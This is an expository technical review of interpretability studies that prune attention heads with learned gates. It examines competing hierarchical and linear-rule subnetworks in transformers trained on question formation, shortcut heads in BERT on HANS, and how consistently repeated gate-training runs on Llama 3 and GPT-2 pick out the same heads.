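The model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, which requires working out how the words group into clauses. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. In this sentence, both rules move "does".

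The rules disagree when the subject has a relative clause of its own:

| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Linear rule | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen built the dataset for *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) to test which rule neural networks prefer. Linguists had long debated a similar question about children. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that would distinguish the two rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one.

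The training data therefore contains no questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject. Half of its 100,000 examples pair a statement with its question, and in the other half the model has to copy a statement unchanged. The copied statements do include relative clauses on the subject, so the model has seen sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing.

The in-distribution test set has 1,000 examples of the same ambiguous kinds as the training questions. The generalisation set has 10,000 statements with a relative clause on the subject. The score is the share of questions that begin with the correct auxiliary ("do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't"). A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both sets, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% in distribution and 0% on the generalisation set.

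Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that transformers do much better on this test when trained for longer. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers fail it, but those studies had stopped training too soon. Accuracy on the new sentence type keeps rising long after in-distribution accuracy levels off. On datasets where earlier work had reported less than 20% accuracy, longer training brought the average across random seeds to 80%.

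Ahuja and colleagues found that the training objective also matters. They compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, and only ordinary language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of the statement and the question, led to high generalisation on all five tasks. Generalisation on English questions averaged about 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. Because the improvement came late, they suspected that the model starts with something like the linear rule and moves to the hierarchical one, so they used gates to look for both.

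### Three ways to train the gates

The model had 6 layers with 8 heads each and 18 million parameters, and Ahuja and colleagues trained it from scratch for 300,000 steps. To prune it, they froze the weights and trained 48 hard concrete gates for 10,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.05 and $\lambda = 0.015$. The loss covered only the auxiliary at the start of the question, so pruning could remove heads that the model needs only for the rest of the question without increasing the loss.

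If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of open heads, it is 0.72 nats when all 48 are open, about the same as the 0.69-nat loss from guessing evenly between two auxiliaries. With ten heads open, the penalty is 0.15 nats.

They trained three masks on each model. $L_{\text{amb}}$ is the average loss on the ambiguous training data, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the average loss on 100 examples from the generalisation set, which distinguish the two rules. The results below are for the model after 15,000 training steps, a little more than one pass through its data.

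| Mask | Gate training minimises, besides the penalty | Accuracy on the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| none (full model) | | 30% |
| ambiguous-data mask | $L_{\text{amb}}$ | 23% |
| correct-answer mask | $L_{\text{dis}}$ | 100% |
| maximised-loss mask | $L_{\text{amb}} - L_{\text{dis}}$ | 0% |

The ambiguous-data mask removed roughly 38 of the 48 heads (about 80%) without hurting in-distribution accuracy. The loss on ambiguous data is the same whichever rule the remaining heads implement, so there was no reason to expect better generalisation. Generalisation in fact fell from 30% to 23%, which shows that a mask can preserve all the behaviour it was trained on and still change what the model does on other data.

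The correct-answer mask raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 100% by closing some heads, without changing any weights. The 100 examples used to train the gates are 1% of the generalisation set, so even if the score includes them, they account for at most one percentage point. The full model therefore contained heads that could support the right answer, along with others that interfered with it.

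A perfect score on the generalisation set doesn't establish that a subnetwork uses the hierarchical rule, because the main auxiliary is the second of two in every sentence there. A subnetwork that always moved the last auxiliary would also score 100%, but it would wrongly turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question beginning with "Do". In-distribution accuracy exposes that shortcut, so Ahuja and colleagues tracked both scores. Other shortcuts could still score highly on both sets. For example, a subnetwork could skip the first auxiliary after "who" or "that" and move the first one that remains, which works on every sentence type in the dataset without any general representation of clauses.

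With the maximised-loss mask, in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the generalisation sentences was 0%. Ahuja and colleagues call this subnetwork "behaviorally equivalent to the linear rule".

### Both subnetworks over the course of training

Ahuja and colleagues saved the model every 1,000 steps and trained all three masks on each saved copy. At about step 6,000, the maximised-loss mask reached 0% on the generalisation set, with perfect in-distribution accuracy. The correct-answer mask reached 100% on the generalisation set at about step 9,000, when the full model scored 5%. At eight examples per step, the model had seen 72,000 examples by step 9,000, less than one pass through the data.

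Both subnetworks could still be found at the end of training. The maximised-loss mask's accuracy on the generalisation set occasionally jumped during the first third of training. Over the last two thirds, it stayed at 0%, and the correct-answer mask's accuracy stayed at 100%. Meanwhile, the full model's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule.

A mask could already produce correct answers at step 9,000, which suggests that the model had learned the hierarchical rule by then. Much of the delay before the improvement that Murty and colleagues found therefore seems to be the time it takes for the heads that support the right answer to outweigh the others.

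Ahuja and colleagues describe the two subnetworks as competing. The masks support the weaker claim that both are present in the same weights. They don't measure how much each subnetwork contributes when all 48 heads are open, which is when any competition would occur. The two subnetworks may also overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues found that subnetworks in BERT that generalised differently shared a core of heads.

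### Controls

Gate training might produce these behaviours by itself, whatever the model has learned. To check this, Ahuja and colleagues applied all three procedures to networks with random, untrained weights, and all three failed. So training 48 gates on a hundred examples is not enough to create either rule in an untrained network. But this control is easy to pass, because an untrained network has no useful word vectors and can't do the task at all. In a trained model, gate training might still create a new behaviour by combining parts that the model uses for something else.

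As a more demanding control, Ahuja and colleagues trained new models on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. These models generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, without the fluctuations of the original models. The maximised-loss procedure no longer reached 0% accuracy. The lowest accuracy across 128 combinations of gate learning rate, penalty and number of steps was 25%, which is what random guessing among the four auxiliaries would give. A mask that always produced the same auxiliary would also score about 25% if the four were equally common.

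They also tried the reverse, adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule. The full model settled at 0% on the generalisation set, and the correct-answer procedure never found a subnetwork with 100% on both test sets. Later in training it found masks with higher generalisation scores, but their in-distribution accuracy was very low, so judging by generalisation scores alone, someone could have mistaken these masks for traces of the hierarchical rule.

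These two controls are the best evidence that the masks reflect something the model learned. The architecture, the number of gates, and more than 90% of the training data were the same, yet each subnetwork disappeared when the data ruled out the corresponding rule. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the training data makes the model develop both subnetworks.

The number of heads matters too. In models with 4 or 16 heads per layer, as in those with 8, both subnetworks formed early and lasted throughout training. With one head per layer, both procedures failed on average across five seeds. Yet the full one-head model scored about 70% on the generalisation set, compared with 60% for the model with 4 heads per layer.

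Ahuja and colleagues don't explain the one-head result. Gate training may have missed a good mask, which would be easy to check by testing all 64 masks that six gates allow. A more likely explanation is that the gates were too coarse. If both rules use the same head, opening or closing its gate can't separate them.

The same limit applies to the model trained on disambiguated data. The failed search can show only that no linear-rule subnetwork made of whole heads was found. Traces of the linear rule could remain inside heads that the model also needs for the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless take the failed search as strong evidence that no linear-rule subnetwork ever forms in this model.

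### Whether 0% means the linear rule

The correct-answer mask has a definite target, since the gates must make the main auxiliary likely. The maximised-loss mask has no such target. Its gates only have to make the main auxiliary unlikely, and the objective is indifferent to what replaces it. For the walrus who doesn't sing, these two sets of probabilities are equally good:

| does (correct) | doesn't (first auxiliary) | do | don't | Loss being maximised |
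|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Both rows give 0% accuracy, but only the top row follows the linear rule. A subnetwork could even put a noun at the front and still score 0%.

The objective also has no lower bound. The loss on one example is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct auxiliary, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Lowering $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the loss, more than three times the penalty for keeping all 48 heads. If the losses on the two datasets have equal weight, gate training can keep lowering the objective by making the correct auxiliary even less likely on examples the model already gets wrong.

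McCoy and colleagues took low accuracy as a sign of the linear rule because most of their recurrent networks began the question with either the main auxiliary or the first one more than 98% of the time. A network that rarely chose the main auxiliary was therefore nearly always choosing the first. However, those networks were not trained to avoid the correct answer. Ahuja and colleagues selected their subnetwork for being wrong, so the same pattern needs to be checked again there, but they report the subnetwork's accuracy rather than which wrong word it chose.

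A later paper, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), uses a similar shorthand on the same task. It measures the average probability of the main auxiliary and takes 0% to mean that the model always moves the first auxiliary. That is reasonable for ordinary trained models, but a model at 0% could instead be giving the probability to any other word.

The design of the dataset is one of several facts that still make the linear reading likely for the maximised-loss mask. McCoy and colleagues left out sentences whose two auxiliaries are identical or differ in number. If the main auxiliary is "does", the other one must therefore be "doesn't". A wrong answer of "do" or "don't" would neither occur in the statement nor agree with its subject. The subnetwork gets every in-distribution question right, so it can copy or agree correctly there. To answer "do" or "don't", it would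 have to lose that ability only when the subject has a relative clause. The objective allows this, but moving the first auxiliary is a much simpler way to satisfy it.

In 128 attempts on models trained on disambiguated data, maximising the loss never pushed accuracy below chance. If this method could easily make a trained model give arbitrary wrong answers on one type of sentence while leaving the others intact, it should have worked on these models too. The 0% result therefore depends on something the model learns from ambiguous data, and the linear rule is the obvious candidate.

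Two other tasks provide more direct evidence. In the tense task, the model changes a past-tense sentence into the present and must choose between singular and plural verbs. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with "zebra", while the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". The gates' loss here covered the whole output sentence, and Ahuja and colleagues found that maximising it made training highly unstable. They instead rewrote the generalisation set so that each main verb agreed with the nearest noun, and used 1% of the rewritten examples to train the gates to produce those answers.

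This procedure also found a linear-rule subnetwork and a hierarchical one, and both persisted through training. The objection about arbitrary wrong answers doesn't apply here, because only the linear answer lowers the loss. The model and task were different, with 4 layers and therefore 32 heads, so this result supports the interpretation of the question-formation result but doesn't prove it.

In the simple-agreement task, the model reads the start of a present-tense sentence, such as "my zebra by the yaks", and predicts the verb. Ahuja and colleagues maximised the loss as they had for questions, but here the score compares only the verb's singular and plural forms. When the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, the wrong form is the one that the linear rule predicts. A subnetwork that always chose the wrong number would fail on the in-distribution sentences, where all the nouns have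 the same number. The results again matched those for questions.

The tense task is weaker evidence for the hierarchical subnetwork. The first noun there is always the subject of the main verb, so a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun also gets a perfect score. Ahuja and colleagues raised this problem about models trained only to produce the output sentence from the input. Those models scored well on tense, but a linear classifier given their internal vectors identified the grammatical category of words only 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the language models. Ahuja and colleagues also tested the full language model on every verb in the simple-agreement sentences, and it did much better than the 33% it would get by agreeing with the first noun. Neither test examined the pruned subnetworks, which could still rely on the shortcut.

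Counting how often the maximised-loss mask's wrong answer is the first auxiliary would easily settle the question-formation result. So would training the gates on linear-rule answers, as in the tense task, with "doesn't" as the target for the walrus sentence.

Even then, the result would apply only to the first word of the question. McCoy and colleagues scored only that word because their models rarely produced the complete question that either rule predicts. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) found that, on question formation, a plain transformer's full outputs favoured the linear rule, while a second measure favoured the hierarchical one. Results could differ even more between measures for a subnetwork whose gates were trained only on the opening auxiliary.

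### What decides which rule wins

The masks show that both rules can be found in the model but don't explain why the full model usually ends up closer to the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues looked for the reason in the simplicity of the rules. For the simple-agreement task, they wrote one grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and another in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. They then scored each grammar $G$ on the training data $D$ by

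$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(D \mid G) + \log p(G) + \text{constant},$$

where $p(D \mid G)$ measures how well the grammar fits the data and $p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. On data with 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar scored −1006 and the linear one −1235. The linear grammar fitted slightly better but needed many more rules. Transformers trained on this data chose the hierarchically correct main verb nearly 100% of the time.

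On data with only 12 sentence types, a crude grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other scored −172, better than the hierarchical grammar at −203 and the linear one at −220. Transformers trained on that data scored close to 50%, showing no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues describe this match as a correlation and do not claim that the models represent the grammars internally.

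Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the outcome to particular sentences in the training data. They used the same question task and model size, with 50 random seeds for each dataset, and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. All the models were perfect in distribution. However, all 50 failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the copied statements had a relative clause on the subject, whereas models strongly favoured the rule when every copied statement had one.

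This complicates the explanation that ambiguity produces both subnetworks, because the questions were equally ambiguous in all of these datasets but the models learned different rules. Either the hierarchical subnetwork also needs the right copying data to form, or it forms regardless and stays too weak to affect the answer. Qin and colleagues measured whole models and did no pruning, but training a correct-answer mask on the models trained without those sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

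They did find signs of competition in the whole models' behaviour. When the copying data mixed the two kinds of sentence, accuracy on the generalisation set swung widely in some runs, although in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the generalisation set. Two subnetworks whose relative influence keeps shifting could produce these swings, but so could a model that repeatedly loses and relearns one rule. The masks of Ahuja and colleagues support the first explanation, since both subnetworks stayed available through most of training in their models.

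The variety of sentence structures in the copying data also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, models memorised the ones they had seen and didn't extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20, they were often unstable, and with at least 50, they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. This fits the finding that transformers trained on only 12 sentence types had no preference.

### A better score without a cleaner rule

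In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) went further in testing what a high-scoring subnetwork relies on. They trained a transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese, and another to convert English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the generalisation set, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

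They trained a mask on part of the generalisation set and tested it on the rest. In translation, the share of exactly correct outputs rose from 47.0% for the full model to 91.4% for the subnetwork, while in-distribution accuracy hardly changed. For logical formulas, the share rose from 55.3% to 91.2%. On a harder version, in which the phrases modified subjects, it rose from 0% to 57.0% in translation, though the three runs differed widely, and from 0.1% to only 12.4% for logical formulas.

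Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the internal vectors at every layer, so that no linear classifier could recover it. A subnetwork that built its answer from grammatical structure should fail without that information. For indirect objects, erasing either the phrase boundaries or the grammatical relations between words brought the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero, except in translation, where it still got some sentences right when the grammatical relations were erased. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork combines grammatical structure with a method that doesn't depend on grammar, and that the model acquires this second method early in training.

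Their erasure technique removes only what a linear classifier can read, so the surviving accuracy might come from grammatical information stored in a nonlinear form. Their mask was also trained on a generalisation set of 30,000 examples, while Ahuja and colleagues used only 100. But the erasure test could be run on the question-formation masks too, and it would give a better idea of whether the subnetwork that scores 100% uses sentence structure or a shortcut based on words like "who" and "that".

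## Whether repeated runs find the same heads

Anyone who refers to "the subnetwork for question formation" assumes that training the gates again would select much the same heads. Even with the same model weights and data, runs can differ in the order of the training examples and in the random numbers used to initialize or sample the gates. Both depend on a number called the random seed, so the simplest way to test the assumption is to repeat the run with a new seed.

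Redundant heads alone can make runs disagree. Suppose a model has ten pairs of duplicate heads and a task needs one head from each pair. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good masks. If each run selects one at random, two runs will share five of their ten heads on average. Over ten runs, a given head has a 99.9% chance of staying open at least once and a 0.1% chance of staying open every time. Yet all 1,024 subnetworks compute the same thing, so runs with different masks may still have found the same method.

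Retraining the gates on one frozen model is also a different experiment from retraining the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on modular addition in which small changes to a network's settings and starting weights led it to learn a different algorithm. That work compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show whether masks from repeated runs on a single model agree.

### Twelve masks for one BERT

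Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on MNLI with the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A second test set, HANS, contains pairs on which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran".

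The researchers froze the fine-tuned model and put a hard concrete gate on each of its 144 heads and 12 MLP sublayers. When a gate closed, they replaced that part's output with its average (mean ablation). The loss was the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, plus a Lagrangian term that pushed the share of removed parts toward a target. They trained 12 masks at each target, changing only the random seed.

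With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model's 83.3% on ordinary sentence pairs. On the "if" sentences, however, they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Two of the 12 show how little one score reveals about another:

| Test | Full model | Subnetwork 5 | Subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped ("doctor", "president") | 86.7% | 19.5% | 41.4% |
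| Clause under "if" ("artist", "actor") | 33.0% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 does better than the full model on the "if" sentences and far worse on the swapped ones. This can happen under the loss if ordinary pairs rarely contain such constructions, because two masks can then match the full model equally well on those pairs and still treat the constructions differently.

Some of the spread may also come from stopping early, and longer runs might find more of the same heads. The target rose gradually to 50% over the first 9,000 steps and training ended at step 9,300, so the gates had only 300 steps to settle at the final target.

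With 70% of the parts removed, accuracy on ordinary pairs was still 74–76%, but almost every subnetwork failed on almost every adversarial type. A second model, fine-tuned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, showed a smaller version of the same pattern. RoBERTa did too. Its 12 half-size subnetworks scored between 45.6% and 79.8% on the "if" sentences, compared with 83.1% for the full model.

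### Nine heads that stay open every time

Nine heads stayed open in all 24 subnetworks, 12 at each of two levels of sparsity. If the masks were random, the expected number of heads common to the 12 sparser ones alone would be 0.00008, but any method that prefers important heads will exceed that. The nine heads' share of each mask is more informative. No MLP gate ever closed, so removing 70% of the 156 parts left about 35 heads in each sparser subnetwork. About a quarter of those heads were therefore the same in every run, and the rest could vary.

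Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, which a word-overlap shortcut requires. Others attend to the previous token, the next one, or the marker that separates the sentences.

Removing these heads from the full model mostly lowered its scores on the sentences where the shortcut fails:

| Removed from the full model | Ordinary pairs | Swapped | "If" |
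|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| average head outside the core | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% |
| layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| all three of these | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Removing three heads cut the score on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by only 2.9 points. A model must detect that "doctor" and "president" each occur twice before it can detect that they have changed places, and the three heads probably supply that information.

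Removing head 10 of layer 10, which appears in every mask, raised the score on "if" sentences by 8 points, as one would expect of a head that favours the shortcut. The heads common to all the masks therefore include some that supply a basic feature and others that push towards a particular answer, and a head's presence in every mask doesn't show which kind it is.

Eight heads appeared in every mask for the model that compares questions, and five of them were also among the nine. Both models started from the same pretrained BERT, so these heads may have detected repeated words before any fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

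The results were less clear for other architectures. RoBERTa had 11 common heads, but removing them one at a time did less damage. GPT-2 had 12, and removing some of them raised the score on "if" sentences while removing others lowered it. Its sparser subnetworks also scored higher on those sentences on average than its denser ones, the opposite of BERT. The researchers think GPT-2 may have learned shortcuts for answering no as well as for answering yes.

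### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

The fine-tuned BERT learned ordinary pairs early and the adversarial ones much later. A well-known explanation for a similar delay in small networks, called grokking, is that two subnetworks compete. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons from scratch. Each input was a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed, undisclosed positions. The network soon fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on new strings stayed at chance until much later, when it jumped to 100%.

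At several points in training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as the network's answers stayed the same. The number left, which they call the effective sparsity, fell by orders of magnitude at the jump. In five runs the final subnetwork had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Those neurons had been inactive while the network was memorising. Their weights then grew rapidly, while the weights of the other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a sparse subnetwork that generalises well takes over from a dense one that generalises poorly.

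Applied to BERT, the two accounts make different predictions:

| | Competing subnetworks | Shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Heads common to subnetworks that generalise and those that don't | few | many |
| Smallest adequate subnetwork once the model generalises | shrinks | grows |
| Removing the shortcut's heads from the full model | helps, or does little | harms generalisation |

Bhaskar and colleagues tested all three predictions of the competing account. The nine common heads are evidence against the first, especially since the same nine appear in masks trained on a copy of the model saved just before it began to generalise. The removals are evidence against the third.

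To test the second, they pruned saved copies of the model in steps of 5% and recorded the sparsest subnetwork whose accuracy was within 3 points of the full model's. For ordinary pairs, this subnetwork stayed nearly the same size throughout training, but for adversarial pairs it grew steeply as the model began to generalise.

The result on size is the weakest of the three, because the masks seem to have been trained on ordinary pairs only. Heads chosen for ordinary pairs may well be too few for adversarial ones, even if some other small subnetwork handles both. The grammar masks of Ahuja and colleagues also generalised well or badly depending on their training data. Training BERT's masks on adversarial pairs would show whether the smallest subnetwork that generalises is large.

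The two studies also measure size differently. Merrill and colleagues require a subnetwork to give the same answer as the full network on every input, so before the jump it also has to reproduce the full network's guesses. In the BERT study, a subnetwork only has to come close to the full network's accuracy. Before BERT generalises, its accuracy on adversarial pairs is low, and any small subnetwork that follows the shortcut will match that accuracy.

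Both accounts may still be right about their own models. In the parity task, knowing one or two of the three numbers doesn't help predict the answer, so a partial solution can't be used to build the full one. In the sentence task, the correct solution also uses the feature behind the shortcut. BERT starts fine-tuning with useful heads from pretraining, whereas the parity network starts from random weights. Weight decay also shrank whatever the parity network no longer needed, and Merrill and colleagues credit it with making the network sparse. Fine-tuning BERT for a few passes at a low learning rate does much less to remove its old features.

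The grammar models of Ahuja and colleagues do not fit either account neatly. They trained the models from scratch on a task with two rival rules, yet could still find masks for both rules at the end of training.

### Fitting the same gates twice

A single mask can't show whether an open head is needed or whether nothing in training pushed its gate closed. Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice to tell these cases apart. Their method, causal head gating, uses soft gates between 0 and 1 on a frozen model and a loss that rewards the correct text. They first train the gates with no penalty, then train one copy from there with a weak push towards open, which gives the values $G^+$, and another with a weak push towards closed, which gives $G^-$.

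A head that helps with the task should stay open both times, and a head that gets in the way should close both times. An idle head goes wherever the penalty sends it. The scores for the three roles follow from this:

$$\text{facilitating} = G^-, \qquad \text{interfering} = 1 - G^+, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = G^+(1 - G^-) .$$

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
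| helps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| gets in the way | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| idle | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The irrelevance formula comes from the paper's table. The running text swaps the two matrices and gives $G^-(1-G^+)$, which would score the idle head at 0.0006. The three scores add up to $1 + G^-(1-G^+)$, so the swapped product is the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. It is large only when a gate stays open under pressure to close and closes under pressure to open.

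Unlike the L0 penalty of the earlier sections, the penalty here is proportional to $a$, up to a cut-off, where each gate is $g = \operatorname{sigmoid}(a)$. It therefore pushes every gate parameter with the same constant force $|\lambda|$. If opening a head's gate to $g$ lowers the loss by $\Delta\, g$, the loss pushes back with force $\Delta\, g(1-g)$. This force is at most $\Delta/4$, so it can offset the push towards closed only if $\Delta > 4|\lambda|$.

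As with hard concrete gates, the starting value matters. For $\Delta = 10|\lambda|$, the forces balance at $g = 0.11$ and $g = 0.89$. A gate that starts above 0.11 settles at 0.89, and one that starts below it closes permanently, although the head is equally useful in both cases. Nam and colleagues therefore start both fits from the same point, so that a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ reflects the penalty alone. Runs with different seeds don't have a common starting point, so their gates can differ even when the heads are equally useful.

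### Ten runs on Llama 3

These gates were fitted on four Llama 3 models with three sets of tasks, ten times each. The table gives the range across the four models, counting a head as having a role if its score is at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in all 10 runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all 10 runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
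| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

In the smallest model, which has 512 heads, about 6 heads facilitated syntax in every run and about 370 did in at least one. A list of "the syntax heads" taken from a single trained mask would therefore change substantially in the next run.

Requiring all ten runs to agree is strict, however, and each added run widens the gap between the share of heads that have a role in at least one run and the share that have it in every run. The average frequency with which heads repeat a role is a fairer measure. In the average run, 25.6% of heads facilitated syntax, while about 70% did so in at least one run. The heads in that 70% therefore facilitated syntax in roughly 36% of runs on average. The same calculation gives about 42% for commonsense and 69% for mathematics.

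Chance alone would produce even less agreement, so the runs do select some heads more often than others. If each run picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would appear at least once in ten runs, compared with the 70% observed, and practically none would appear in all ten.

Mathematics was the most repeatable task and also used the most heads, 52.6% on average. When a model has less redundancy for a task, gate training has fewer alternative sets of heads to choose from. Nam and colleagues attribute the larger share to the need for multi-step computation. This is plausible, but the mathematics data also require long answers in English and mathematical notation.

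In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated syntax in some run and 57.2% interfered with it in some run. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads must have done both. In the other three models, the minimum is between 19% and 29%. Unless gates often behave in the contradictory way described above, which Nam and colleagues suggest is rare, these heads facilitated syntax in one run and interfered with it in another. Whether a head interferes therefore depends on which other heads are open, so the label "interfering head" applies only within a particular mask.

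The number of heads that play each role is much more stable than the identity of those heads. Score distributions correlated at 0.95 or higher between every pair of models, and at 0.99 on average. Models of different sizes have different numbers of heads, so only their overall distributions can be compared, and these correlations don't show that particular heads correspond.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient subnetworks with little overlap, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version uses the phrase "multiple sparse task-sufficient sub-circuits". The evidence that there are several subnetworks is good. Whether they overlap little is harder to judge from these figures, because two runs can share many heads even when all ten share almost none. The average overlap between pairs of runs would answer this question.

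### What the checks on these scores establish

To check the scores, Nam and colleagues ranked the heads by score, using the gates fitted with the push towards open. They went down each ranking and compared the probability of the correct text with the gates set to 0 (closed) and to 1 (open). Closing facilitating heads lowered the probability, closing irrelevant heads left it about the same, and closing interfering heads raised it until no genuinely interfering heads were left.

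This confirms that the scores describe what the heads do in combination with the gates learned in the same run. It doesn't test whether a head plays the same role in the intact model or under another run's mask, and the seed results suggest that many would not.

A comparison with causal mediation analysis provides more independent evidence. In that method, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and copies a single head's output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. If the model's answer changes accordingly, the head carries the relevant information. In six word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, one prompt in each pair contained ten worked examples and the other contained the same examples with their answers shuffled. In other tasks, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB.

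Heads identified by mediation in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads on both sets of tasks ($p < 10^{-8}$ and $p < 10^{-15}$). However, each head's score was its highest value over 10 or 20 runs. On syntax, most heads reach 0.5 in at least one of ten runs, so a high maximum is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the groups is still informative because every head had the same number of chances. It shows that heads with an established function tend to belong to some sufficient subnetwork, but not that a given run will find them.

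### Separating two ways of being told what to do

The antonym task requires the model both to work out what the examples ask for and to produce the opposite of a word. An ordinary mask keeps the heads for both. In contrastive causal head gating, Nam and colleagues train one mask to keep performance on one version of a task and lose it on another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{version to keep}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{version to lose}) .$$

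One version of the prompt conveyed the task through ten examples, and the other gave a written instruction and one example. The mask was trained on five of the six word tasks and tested on the sixth, so success required heads that serve the prompt format in general.

Accuracy fell to zero or close to it on the format each mask was trained to remove. Masks trained to remove the ten-example format left instructions working well on three of the six tasks, and masks trained to remove instruction-following left the ten-example format working well on four. For plurals, removing instruction-following cut accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. Removing the ten-example format cut accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on instructions also dropped to 21%.

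Nam and colleagues say that the two abilities "may be separable" at the level of heads, and that wording is about right. Testing on a task left out of training guards well against masks that merely damage one task. But part of the loss rewards wrong answers of any kind, as in the maximised-loss masks of the previous section, so a mask could succeed by disrupting how the model reads a long list of examples instead of how it infers the task from them. The role of the penalty is also unclear, because each $\mathcal{L}$ as printed contains the same penalty on the gates, so the two penalties cancel and nothing favours a small mask. The published results also do not show whether different runs would suppress the same heads.

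### Why agreement differs between studies

The BERT masks had a stable core of about a quarter of their heads, but the Llama masks had almost no stable core on syntax. The studies differ in model, task, sparsity, what replaces a closed head, and loss. The BERT masks were trained to match the full model's predictions, while the Llama masks were trained only to make the correct text likely.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, compared these two kinds of loss while keeping the rest of the method the same. They trained gates on GPT-2's edges, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one, and measured overlap as the number of edges two subnetworks share divided by the number that appear in either. These are the lowest overlaps they found between runs:

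| Task | Loss on the correct answer | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.064 | 0.340 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.109 | 0.344 |

The KL loss kept more edges, but the difference in size is far too small to explain the gap. The more likely reason is that fewer subnetworks can match a whole distribution over the vocabulary than can choose the right name. A subnetwork can do well on a task loss even when its output distribution is far from the full model's. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a subnetwork, found with a task loss on the same task, that chose the right name 93.1% of the time but had a KL divergence of 6.69 from GPT-2. If that figure is in nats, the subnetwork gave the tokens that GPT-2 expects about 800 times less probability than GPT-2 did, as a geometric average.

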